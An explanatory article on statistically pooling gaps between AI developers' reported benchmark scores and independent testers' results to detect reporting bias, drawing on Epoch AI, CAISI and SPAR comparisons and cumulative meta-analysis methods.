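# Pooling evidence of reporting bias across successive AI model releases

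## What one release can and cannot show

Reporting bias in AI testing is a systematic difference, intended or not, between the results a developer publishes and those a fair test would find, in the developer's favour. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models and publish the results with each release (one model, or one family published together). A single release is seldom enough to detect published scores that are about a point too high, because chance alone moves a measured score by more than that. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial is too small to show whether a drug works, so they pool the evidence by combining many trials into one estimate or test. Researchers can pool evidence from successive model releases in a similar way.

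### What developers publish

Most numbers in a release announcement are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a method of marking, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, reviewed the announcements of 139 releases by 11 developers in 2025 and counted 231 benchmarks, 63% of which were used by only one developer. In their view, developers choose what to highlight more for market positioning than for scientific comparison. None of the 231 benchmarks concerned safety, which developers usually cover in longer technical documents called model cards or system cards.

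Those documents report on dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes tests that the company ran before release under its own risk policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra rated the model's cyber capability "Critical", and the company strengthened its protections accordingly. But developers also use such tests to argue that a capability is absent. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of these documents, quotes a passage that presents a set of hacking challenges as a way to rule out danger. The passage reasons that a model without the necessary skills would probably not help an expert attacker much. A low score therefore makes the developer look better, and a half-hearted effort to draw out the model's abilities is enough to produce one.

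A developer therefore gains from high scores on ability and, often, from low scores on danger. This interest can affect the scores it reports even if it doesn't cheat. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison. It ran the same tests with many plausible instructions to the model and found that most published scores were above the median of the results. The paper notes that a developer may simply report the score from the instruction that worked best during development.

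Third-party evaluation is rare. *The novelty exposed* (2026) surveyed 40 technical reports on openly downloadable language models and found that eight included a third-party evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported no known third-party testing of Chinese systems before their release.

### The gap and its standard error

When an independent score exists, the natural measure is the gap, g, which is the developer's score minus the independent tester's score for the same model on the same test, in percentage points. If a developer reports 72.0% and the tester finds 70.5%, g is +1.5. For a danger test, where a low score is reassuring, g is the tester's score minus the developer's, so a positive g always means the developer's figure is more flattering.

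A language model can answer the same question differently on each attempt, so g would vary from one measurement to the next even if both parties were fair. The standard error, s, is the typical size of the chance error in one measured gap. With s at 2.7 points, about two thirds of measured gaps fall within 2.7 points of the true one, and 95% fall within 5.3. Dividing g by s gives the z-value, which is the gap measured in standard errors.

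A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim it is designed to refute. For reporting bias, the null hypothesis is that the average gap is no larger than ordinary differences of method could explain. This limit is called the tolerance. With a tolerance of half a point, an average gap of 2 points would count as bias, but a gap of 0.4 would not. The false-positive rate is the probability that the test signals bias when the average gap is within the tolerance. Researchers conventionally accept a rate of 5%. Power is the probability that the test detects a bias of a given size when it exists. A test with 80% power against a bias of 3 points would detect such a bias four times in five.

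### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, has compared its results with developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates answer 65% of the questions correctly, and skilled people from other fields answer 34% correctly even with access to the web. From the models released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested, Epoch took the best performer from each of eight developers and looked up the developer's own score in papers, blog posts and model documentation.

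Epoch then tested each model separately. It treated its own score as the true average and its own standard error as the spread, and tested whether the developer's score could plausibly come from that distribution. The test is two-sided, so a surprising gap in either direction counts. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a gap is statistically significant if z lies beyond ±1.96. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the null hypothesis, here with a tolerance of zero, is true.

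| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap g | Epoch's standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | +0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | +0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | +1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | +0.25 | 0.80 |
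| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | +0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | +0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

No model's result is close to statistically significant. Every z-score lies between −1 and +1, and the smallest p-value is 0.32. The standard errors average 2.7 points, which is the basis for the example value above. Epoch concluded that most reported scores are close to its own and that systematic overestimation is rare.

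The Mistral row does not strictly belong in the table, because Mistral had published no GPQA score for that model and Epoch used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed. Epoch also notes that it tested only one model per developer on a single benchmark, and that its method does not protect against a systematic error in its own testing. Scores are now so high that a developer could exaggerate the best model's result by at most four points. Artificial Analysis puts that model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 96.3%. OpenAI's own figure, as reproduced by the software company Vellum, is 96.0%, which makes g −0.3. Vals AI says on its *GPQA Diamond* page that it no longer runs the benchmark on new releases because scores have reached the ceiling.

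A single release can reveal a large gap between a developer's reported score and an independent measurement. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The 10-point gap is more than three standard errors, and one that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. Epoch attributed it to differences in evaluation settings, so even a large gap is not enough to establish bias.

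### Which errors belong in s

Epoch's standard errors measure a slightly different uncertainty from the one that matters for reporting bias. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the chance error of a benchmark score into two parts. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, because another 198 questions of the same kind would have been a little easier or harder for the model. Prediction noise, or run-to-run error, comes from the model's varying answers to the same question. An estimate of how good a model is at science in general must count both, but Wang observes that prediction noise is enough when only one fixed set of questions matters. A check on a developer's GPQA figure is close to the fixed-set case, because Epoch and the developer use the same 198 questions. If those questions happen to suit the model, they raise both scores, and subtracting one score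 from the other removes the advantage.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for comparing two models on the same questions. It serves equally well for one model that two parties have tested:

s² = (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / n

Here n is the number of questions, K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of times the developer and the tester ran the whole test, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average run-to-run variances of the score on a single question. The term ω² measures how much the difference between the two parties' expected scores varies from question to question. If both test the same model in the same way, their expected scores agree on every question and ω² is zero. If their instructions or settings differ, some questions become easier under one party's setup than under the other's, so ω² is above zero and the error from the choice of questions only partly cancels.

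The Qwen 3 row gives an idea of the sizes. At a score of 70.7%, a single run over 198 questions has a standard error of 3.2 points with both kinds of noise included. Epoch's figure is 2.7. Epoch runs most models 16 times on this benchmark, and if it did so here, the drop from 3.2 to 2.7 implies a run-to-run error of about 1.8 points for one run and 0.5 for the average of 16. Nearly all of the 2.7 would then be error from the choice of questions, much of which should cancel. (For Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch's standard errors equal what the formula gives for a single run, so those scores may rest on fewer runs.)

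The other correction makes s larger. Epoch treats the developer's score as free of error, although that score also varies from run to run. Epoch had little choice, because developers often publish only averages, a practice that *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticizes. Practice differs between companies and tests. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the company's scores are normally averages of five trials. In the Qwen example, s would be about 0.9 points if the developer did five runs and Epoch did 16, with identical methods. It would be 1.9 if the developer did a single run. It would be about 4 if the two had used entirely different questions.

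The table hints that 2.7 is too high for this benchmark. If it were right, five or six of the eight z-values should lie between −1 and +1. All eight do, which would happen by chance only about one time in twenty. But eight values are few, and there are also reasons to doubt a very small s. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with various prompts and temperatures (a setting that controls how random the answers are) and got average scores from 74% to 80%. It saw variation of about that size even without changing the implementation. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* also warns that the usual formulas tend to understate uncertainty, often badly, on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. An outsider doesn't have the developer's answers to each question, and usually doesn't know its number of runs, so they cannot calculate ω² or s. 2.7 is a reasonable stand-in when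 two parties' methods are similar but not the same.

### A bias of one point

Suppose a developer's scores are on average exactly 1 point too high, s is 2.7 and the tolerance is zero. The measured gap must then reach 5.3 points to be significant in Epoch's two-sided test. The bias accounts for only 1 point, so chance must add the other 4.3, or 1.6 standard errors, which happens in fewer than 6% of releases. In another 1%, chance moves the gap so far the other way that the test indicates an error against the developer's interest. The test therefore flags about 7% of releases from the biased developer and 5% of those from an honest one.

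A one-sided test, which can detect only flattering gaps, does a little better, with a threshold of 4.4 points and 10% power. A tolerance of half a point raises the threshold to 4.9 points and lowers the power to 7%, which removes most of that gain. The biased developer's gap would be negative in more than a third of releases. The bias would have to be about 7.6 points for the two-sided test to reach 80% power. Miller gets nearly the same figure, 7.5 points, in an example with two different models, 198 questions and ten runs for each model.

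Even if more careful measurement reduced s to 0.9 points, as in the Qwen example with identical methods, a one-sided test would still miss a one-point bias in more than two thirds of releases.

This matters for Epoch's conclusion. If s is 2.7, the chance that all eight tests would be insignificant is 66% if none of the scores is biased and 58% if every score is biased by 1 point. The absence of significant results is therefore almost no help in distinguishing between no bias and a 1-point bias. It is evidence against large biases, because an inflation of 8 or 10 points in even one of these scores would probably have produced a significant result.

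The signs of the gaps are more suggestive, since six of the eight are positive. If positive and negative gaps were equally likely, six or more of eight would be positive about 14% of the time, so this is weak evidence. It becomes somewhat stronger without the Mistral score, which Mistral did not produce, because six of the remaining seven gaps are positive, and the chance of at least that many is about 6%. A flaw in Epoch's set-up that lowered every model's score would produce the same pattern. *Close, But How Close?*, a project from SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, made a larger but rougher comparison. It matched 194 pairs of developers' and independent scores on various benchmarks and also found a positive average gap, of +5.0 points, although SPAR's methods page, *How We Built This*, oddly describes a gap of +0.2 as typical.

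Counting signs discards most of the information in the table. It gives Llama 4 Maverick's +2.8 the same weight as Qwen 3's +0.4, and it leaves out that Epoch measured Grok 4 more precisely than Opus 4.1. An estimate that adds up the gaps, weighting each by its precision, can use both the size of each gap and how precisely it was measured.

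## What a gap between reported and independent scores may mean

Adding up gaps over many releases reduces the chance error, but everything else that recurs stays in the total, and not all of it is the developer's doing. A gap compares two measurements, and either can be off. Let D be the developer's score, T the independent tester's, and F the score from a fair test, meaning a competent test of the released model with the number of runs fixed in advance. For a test of ability,

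g = D − T = (D − F) − (T − F)

Here D − F is the developer's error and T − F is the tester's. Reporting bias is the part of D − F that recurs in the developer's favour. A g of +4 can mean that the developer's score is exactly right and the tester's is 4 points too low, or that the tester's score is exactly right and the developer's is 4 points too high.

### Six causes of a positive gap

| Cause | Does it recur across releases? | Is it reporting bias? |
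|---|---|---|
| Chance | No, it averages out | No |
| Different test set-ups | Yes, while both parties keep their methods | Only if the developer presents a favourable set-up as an ordinary one |
| Publishing the best of several runs or variants | Yes, if it is the developer's habit | Yes |
| Testing a model other than the one released | Sometimes | Yes if the developer did it, no if the tester did |
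| Weak effort or technical faults on the tester's side | Often | No |
| Misstatement | Only if the developer repeats it | Yes |

GPQA Diamond, the science test in Epoch AI's comparison, leaves little room for differences in set-up, because the tester only has to present a question with four possible answers. Even so, Epoch AI found that four popular software packages use different wording for the instruction and default temperatures from 0 to 1. Set-ups can differ much more when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real faults in 12 public code projects. A program called a scaffold gives the model its instructions and tools. Changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a 23-point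 difference between its own interface and a standard one on tau-bench, a simulation of customer service.

Whether a gap between reported and independent scores is bias depends on what the developer claims. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a borderline case. Z.ai recommends an instruction that asks the model for an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government agency that tests AI models, used this instruction for the mathematics tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and reported that scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester using a standard instruction could therefore have found a large gap on similar tests. Calling that gap bias would be harsh, because Z.ai publishes the instruction and anyone can copy it. It would be bias if Z.ai had kept the instruction private and invited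 comparison with models that had no such help.

A developer can also run a test several times and publish the highest score. Each published score is a real result, but independent scores will tend to be lower because the best run is partly luck. If the chance errors in single runs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of two runs is on average 0.56σ above the true score, the best of five 1.16σ and the best of ten 1.54σ. For GPQA Diamond, σ is about 1.8 points, so the average excess would be 1.0, 2.1 and 2.8 points. This counts as reporting bias even if the developer considers it ordinary practice.

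Evidence of a similar habit comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test unreleased variants in private and publish only the rating they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten. The paper's conference abstract adds that the company that tested 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

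To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but a company allowed to withdraw the lower rating would still benefit from it. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097. Part of that 38-point difference may be a real difference in quality, which a later test would confirm, so only the rest would appear as a gap between the reported and independent scores.

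The paper gives inconsistent figures for larger numbers of variants: its summary of findings gives an expected gain of about 100 points for ten variants, while its main text gives about 50 for twenty. Several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge. Still, the principle doesn't depend on the simulation. It also applies to outside measurements, since the Arena ratings came from an independent site and the companies could still choose among them.

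Singh and colleagues also point out that the version on the leaderboard isn't guaranteed to be the one the public can use. A developer that tests a stronger version than it releases overstates the product, and if it does this routinely, the gap will recur. Independent testers can also have the wrong version. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer checkpoint (a version of a model saved later in its training), which did better on hacking tests and was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. Testers with early access may regularly get a less finished model than the one in the developer's announcement, which would produce a recurring gap that isn't the developer's fault.

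Technical faults on the tester's side are a particular problem for pooling. Many testers reach open models through companies that host them, and Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests when they were busy. Epoch's experiment counted each failed request as a wrong answer, though Epoch clears up such errors before publishing its own benchmark scores. Hosts were noticeably worse at running GLM-4.6, which was new, than older models such as Qwen3, and they usually fix the faults with time. But independent testers want to publish soon after a release, when the faults are most common. Their scores could therefore be too low at every release, and when pooled, this repeated error would look like consistent evidence against developers. Testing the same models again a few months later would help, because the part of the gap caused by faulty hosting should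 shrink, while any part caused by a developer's exaggeration should not.

A tester that can afford less testing than the developer will also tend to find a lower score, however careful it is. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (pieces of words) for each attempt on its simulated networks, and the model was still making progress near the limit.

Misstatement means publishing a figure that no test produced, or falsely describing how a test was done. It is the most serious cause and the hardest to establish from gaps, because a false figure and a favourable scaffold can produce the same g. An investigator would need the developer's records of the test to tell them apart. Pooling is also a poor way to look for a single large misstatement, because averaging over many releases would dilute it.

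### CAISI's offset on SWE-bench Verified

CAISI (2026) gives an unusually clear example of a tester's offset, a steady difference between one tester's scores and other testers' scores. In a footnote to its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agency says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than those of other evaluators. It thinks the likely reasons are its instructions to the model, its scaffold and its token limit, which was 500,000 weighted tokens, half of what it allowed on two other agent tests.

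An older model from the same company, DeepSeek R1, suggests how large such a difference can be. State of AI, which publishes a yearly review of the field, quotes 49.2% as DeepSeek's own SWE-bench Verified score for R1. CAISI gives 25.4% in the table that accompanies its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, so g is +23.8. On GPQA, DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1 and CAISI measured 72.6%, so g is −1.1. Since the developer, tester and model are the same in both comparisons, the most likely explanation for the different gaps is that SWE-bench Verified scores depend far more than GPQA scores on how the tester runs the test.

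If an analyst pooled CAISI's SWE-bench Verified scores with developers' own, every developer would seem to exaggerate, and adding more releases would make this false finding more precise. Subtracting a fixed correction would not solve this, because Epoch AI found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. The offset between the two sets of scores probably shrinks as models improve, so a developer's reporting would seem to become more honest over the years even if its behaviour did not change.

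A second tester makes an offset easier to notice. CAISI measured 86.9% on GPQA Diamond for GPT-5, so OpenAI's reported score is 1.2 points below CAISI's and 1.2 points above Epoch AI's. For DeepSeek R1, CAISI's score is 0.9 points above Epoch's. Chance could explain both differences between the testers, but they are about as large as the bias that pooling is meant to find.

Most of CAISI's reports do not allow a comparison between a developer's reported scores and independent ones. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking compares the model's scores with those of other models, not with Moonshot's own figures. The UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment of Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, covers only hacking skills and also includes no developer scores.

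### Flattering results that leave no gap

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score for V4 Pro, and Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. This is evidence that the companies reported those results accurately, but it is limited because CAISI ran these tests to check that it had installed the models correctly. Epoch AI describes the same practice among independent testers, who try different hosts until they can replicate known scores. A tester that finds a lower score than the developer's will look for a fault in its own set-up, and will stop looking once the scores match. This removes real faults, but it also shrinks the gap between the scores, even when the developer's score is too high.

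DeepSeek V4 Pro also looked better on the tests in DeepSeek's report than on CAISI's. DeepSeek's results put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's put it near GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't choose them for their results.

In CAISI's own measurements, V4 Pro was within a point of Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and slightly ahead of it on all three mathematics tests. It was behind by 14 points on a set of hacking challenges (a score CAISI estimated from part of the test), 17 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and 16 on PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. DeepSeek's report included none of those three tests. DeepSeek could hardly have included PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, so hiding bad results would not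 fully explain the difference.

Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 met a similar objection. The company placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where it scored about 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. For Kimi K3, the choice of tests seems to have mattered less. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own results, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked K3 just behind those two models. However, the UK and US institutes found K3 far behind the leading models at hacking. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models reached 28.5.

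A model may do worse on an outsider's tests because the developer chose tests that suit it, because it is better at some things than others, or because it learned the public questions during training. Training on test questions raises both the developer's and the independent tester's scores on the same test, so the effect cancels out of g. Closely related training material can also raise scores substantially. Singh and colleagues trained a model on a fixed amount of material and increased the share taken from Chatbot Arena from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. An independent tester who ran ArenaHard on the finished model would have found the higher figure too.

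The choice of tests can still create a small gap through luck. Suppose a developer runs 30 tests on which the model is equally strong and publishes the better-looking half. The published scores will be too high by about 0.8 times the run-to-run error, or 1.4 points if that error is 1.8. The excess is much smaller if the choice depends mostly on real strengths, as it probably does. The choice has a larger effect on a reader's impression of the model, but that effect doesn't show up in g. It may well count as reporting bias when a developer claims that its model is as good as a rival in general. To measure it, an analyst would have to compare the model's standing among its rivals on the developer's tests with its standing on a set that an outsider fixed in advance. The outsider's set can still favour some models.

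### The five-point average in *Close, But How Close?*

SPAR's 194 pairs, the largest collection of gaps mentioned so far, cover 15 benchmarks and mix many of these causes. *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) describes the collection as the work of one research fellow, Sam Donahue. SPAR reports a mean gap of +5.0 points (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55) and calls this "systematic over-reporting".

The conflicting +0.2 on the methods page comes from an illustration comparing two GPQA Diamond scores for the model MiMo-V2-Flash, 83.7% from the developer and 83.5% from Artificial Analysis. The caption calls this gap typical of the "overall mean over-reporting bias". That can't be right about the mean, since +0.2 is far outside the interval, but it could be right about an ordinary pair. SPAR describes the distribution of gaps as skewed to the right. If, for example, a third of the pairs had gaps of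 about +15 and the rest were near zero, the mean would be about +5. The +5.0 appears on two of the project's pages, once with its interval, whereas the +0.2 describes a single example. The most sensible reading is that +5.0 is the calculated mean and the caption is a mistake, perhaps from confusing the mean with the typical pair.

If the pairs are independent, the interval's width gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation of the gaps, nearly 11 points. Chance error of 2.7 points, the example value, would account for only about 6% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Nearly all the spread must then come from real differences between the pairs, such as the benchmark, the set-up or the match between models.

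This helps explain why Epoch AI, whose largest gap was 2.8 points, concluded that overestimation is rare. Epoch used only GPQA Diamond, where set-up matters little, and SPAR's GPQA example agrees with Epoch's result. SPAR's wider range of benchmarks leaves more room for differences in method. Epoch also compared eight models individually, while SPAR used language models to match model and test names from three databases.

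SPAR's matching of scores is a likely source of large gaps. SPAR grades each pair by whether the model, benchmark and method agree. It discards pairs with different models or benchmarks, but gives pairs with explicitly different methods its lowest grade, bronze. According to the page, the 194 pairs also passed a check on method, so it is unclear how many bronze pairs are in the average. SPAR's own audit found 27 problems, including a tendency to select model variants that reason at length before answering. If the developer's score came from such a variant and the outside score from a quicker one, the pair would show a large gap without any exaggeration. Many of the outside scores come from Artificial Analysis, so any offset in its tests would also affect the average.

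SPAR's mean is therefore decent evidence that published scores are higher than the ones outsiders find, but it is a poor measure of how much developers exaggerate. The project's comparison between countries is more reliable in one respect, because an offset that affects American and Chinese models equally cancels out. The p-value for the difference between them was 0.29. Donahue's description of the project gives 0.13 and slightly different counts of models and benchmarks, probably because the two pages use different versions of the data. Neither value is significant, but this doesn't show that the two groups are equal. With a standard deviation of 11 points and the pairs split evenly between the groups, a simple comparison of averages would find a difference significant only if it were at least about 3 points.

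### Dangerous capabilities

Some of these causes have the opposite effect on tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low score is usually more flattering. Weak effort by the developer can produce a positive gap, while weak effort by the tester produces a negative gap and can hide the developer's bias.

In principle, this reversal could help separate the developer's error from the tester's. Suppose a developer's reported scores are b points too favourable to it on both kinds of test, and the tester's scores are w points too low on both. The average gap in the developer's favour is then b + w on ability tests and b − w on danger tests. If the gaps are +5 and −1, b is 2 and w is 3. But this calculation works only if each error is the same size on both kinds of test, and there is little reason to expect that. For example, a tester that specialises in hacking may be much better at running danger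 tests than mathematics tests.

A developer may not even want a low score. It may gain from a reputation for building the most powerful models, and skill at finding security flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its coming model, Astra. OpenAI's definition covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

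The announcement had drawbacks for OpenAI, which paused some internal work with the model and tightened its security. It also signalled to the public that an exceptionally capable model was on the way, and OpenAI argued that such models should help defenders fix weaknesses before attackers find them. An analyst who looks only for understated danger would miss a developer that exaggerates it. It is safer to use a two-sided test, or to choose the direction before seeing any results.

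Few pairs of reported and independent scores are available to study either possibility. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 on hacking, resistance to attacks that hijack an agent, and safeguards against misuse, but Z.ai published no results on any of the three. Outside testers also tend to build their own safety tests and keep some of them private, so developers cannot report scores on those.

Comparisons between developers and independent testers often have to rely on overall judgements. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports AISI's view that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, so here the developer and the independent tester agree.

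Another outside assessment of the same model is harder to classify. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, found that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the most difficult group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Those failures fit less well with a definition that refers to hardened systems, although failing one set of challenges doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. Neither assessment gives a value for g, because OpenAI's rating is a category and the testers' results are success rates on their own tests.

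## Adding up past releases: cumulative meta-analysis

A meta-analysis statistically pools the results of separate studies, and a cumulative meta-analysis repeats the pooling each time a new study appears. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau et al., 1992) applied this method to 15 treatments and preventive measures for heart attacks. One was streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug tested in 33 trials between 1959 and 1988. The pooled result became statistically significant in 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients. At that point, the odds of dying were 26% lower with the drug (95% interval 8% to 41%). The other 25 trials enrolled 34,542 patients and did little except narrow the interval.

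For reporting bias, a release takes the place of a trial, and its gap g takes the place of the drug's effect.

### The weighted average of eight gaps

A precise gap should count for more than a noisy one. Suppose release i gets a share aᵢ of the total weight, and the shares sum to 1. If the chance errors are independent, the variance of the average is Σaᵢ²sᵢ². Moving a little weight from release j to release i changes that variance in proportion to aᵢsᵢ² − aⱼsⱼ². At the minimum no such move helps, so aᵢsᵢ² must be the same for every release, which makes each share proportional to 1/sᵢ². This gives the inverse-variance average:

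b̂ = Σwᵢgᵢ / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

standard error of b̂ = 1/√Σwᵢ

Here b̂ estimates the average bias b, and statisticians call the sum Σwᵢ the information. If every release has the same s, the standard error of b̂ is s/√k for k releases, so halving it takes four times as many releases.

In Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond, Grok 4 has a standard error of 2.0 and a weight of 0.25, while Claude Opus 4.1 has a standard error of 3.2 and a weight of 0.098. The eight weights sum to 1.202 and the weighted gaps to 0.798. The pooled gap is therefore 0.66 points, with a standard error of 0.91 and a z-value of 0.73. A gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance 47% of the time.

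The pooled estimate is still more informative than the eight separate tests. Its 95% interval runs from −1.1 to +2.5 points, so an average exaggeration of 3 points or more on this benchmark is unlikely. The five-point average in *Close, But How Close?* is far outside the interval, which supports the view that much of that average comes from differences of method on other benchmarks. But even with all eight gaps, a one-sided test would detect a 1-point bias only 29% of the time, compared with 10% for a single release.

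Without the Mistral row, the pooled gap is 1.10 points, with a standard error of 0.97 and a z of 1.13. The table shows the pooled results as each release is added, from oldest to newest, with and without Mistral.

| Release added | Pooled gap, all eight | Standard error | z | Pooled gap, no Mistral | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2407 | −2.70 | 2.70 | −1.00 | – | – | – |
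| DeepSeek R1 | −1.66 | 2.06 | −0.80 | −0.20 | 3.20 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.09 | 1.66 | −0.05 | +1.50 | 2.11 | +0.71 |
| Qwen 3 | +0.04 | 1.41 | +0.03 | +1.08 | 1.66 | +0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.24 | +0.32 | +1.23 | 1.40 | +0.88 |
| Grok 4 | +0.43 | 1.06 | +0.41 | +0.99 | 1.15 | +0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.55 | 1.00 | +0.55 | +1.07 | 1.08 | +0.99 |
| GPT-5 | +0.66 | 0.91 | +0.73 | +1.10 | 0.97 | +1.13 |

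With Mistral included, the first gap keeps the estimate below zero until the fourth release. Without Mistral, the estimate stays between 1.0 and 1.5 from the second release on, while its standard error falls by more than half.

Excluding Mistral is reasonable, since a company can't exaggerate a score it did not report. But Mistral also has the only large negative gap, and excluding it raises the estimate by two thirds. That is a problem if the analyst thought of the reason only after seeing the numbers. Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026) warn about this in *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis*, a chapter for the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. Reviewers who already know the results may choose inclusion rules that leave out studies they find inconvenient. The chapter's remedy is to decide which studies qualify before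 anyone knows the results. For model releases, that would mean announcing the developers, benchmarks and inclusion rules in advance.

Epoch's choice of each developer's best performer may have had a small effect in the other direction. A model is more likely to come out best if Epoch's measurement of it was too high by chance, which would raise Epoch's scores slightly and shrink the gaps.

### When the true gaps differ

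The calculation so far is a fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that every release has the same true gap, b, and that the measured gaps differ only by chance. A random-effects analysis assumes instead that the true gaps vary from release to release around an average b, with standard deviation tau. Each measured gap then has two sources of spread, so its weight becomes 1/(sᵢ² + tau²).

The usual way to estimate tau compares the scatter of the measured gaps with the scatter that chance alone would produce:

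Q = Σwᵢ(gᵢ − b̂)²

tau² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ), or zero if this is negative

If the true gaps are all equal, Q averages k − 1, and any excess is a sign of heterogeneity. For the eight Epoch rows, Q is 2.5, well below the expected 7, so the estimate of tau is zero and both kinds of analysis give 0.66. The zero estimate is weak evidence that the true gaps are equal, because a 95% interval for tau runs from 0 to about 1.9 points. If tau were 1.9, the standard error of the pooled gap would be 1.15 instead of 0.91.

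The choice of statistical model matters more when the gaps vary widely. The gaps for the 194 pairs in *Close, But How Close?* have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If each gap had a chance error of 2.7 points, a fixed-effect analysis would give the average a standard error of 0.19 and an interval from 4.6 to 5.4. The project's interval, 3.5 to 6.5, is about four times as wide because it reflects how much the gaps actually vary.

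Heterogeneity also limits how far better measurement can reduce the standard error. If tau is 2 points, the standard error from eight releases can't fall below 2/√8, or about 0.7 points, even if each gap is known exactly, and only adding more releases can lower that limit.

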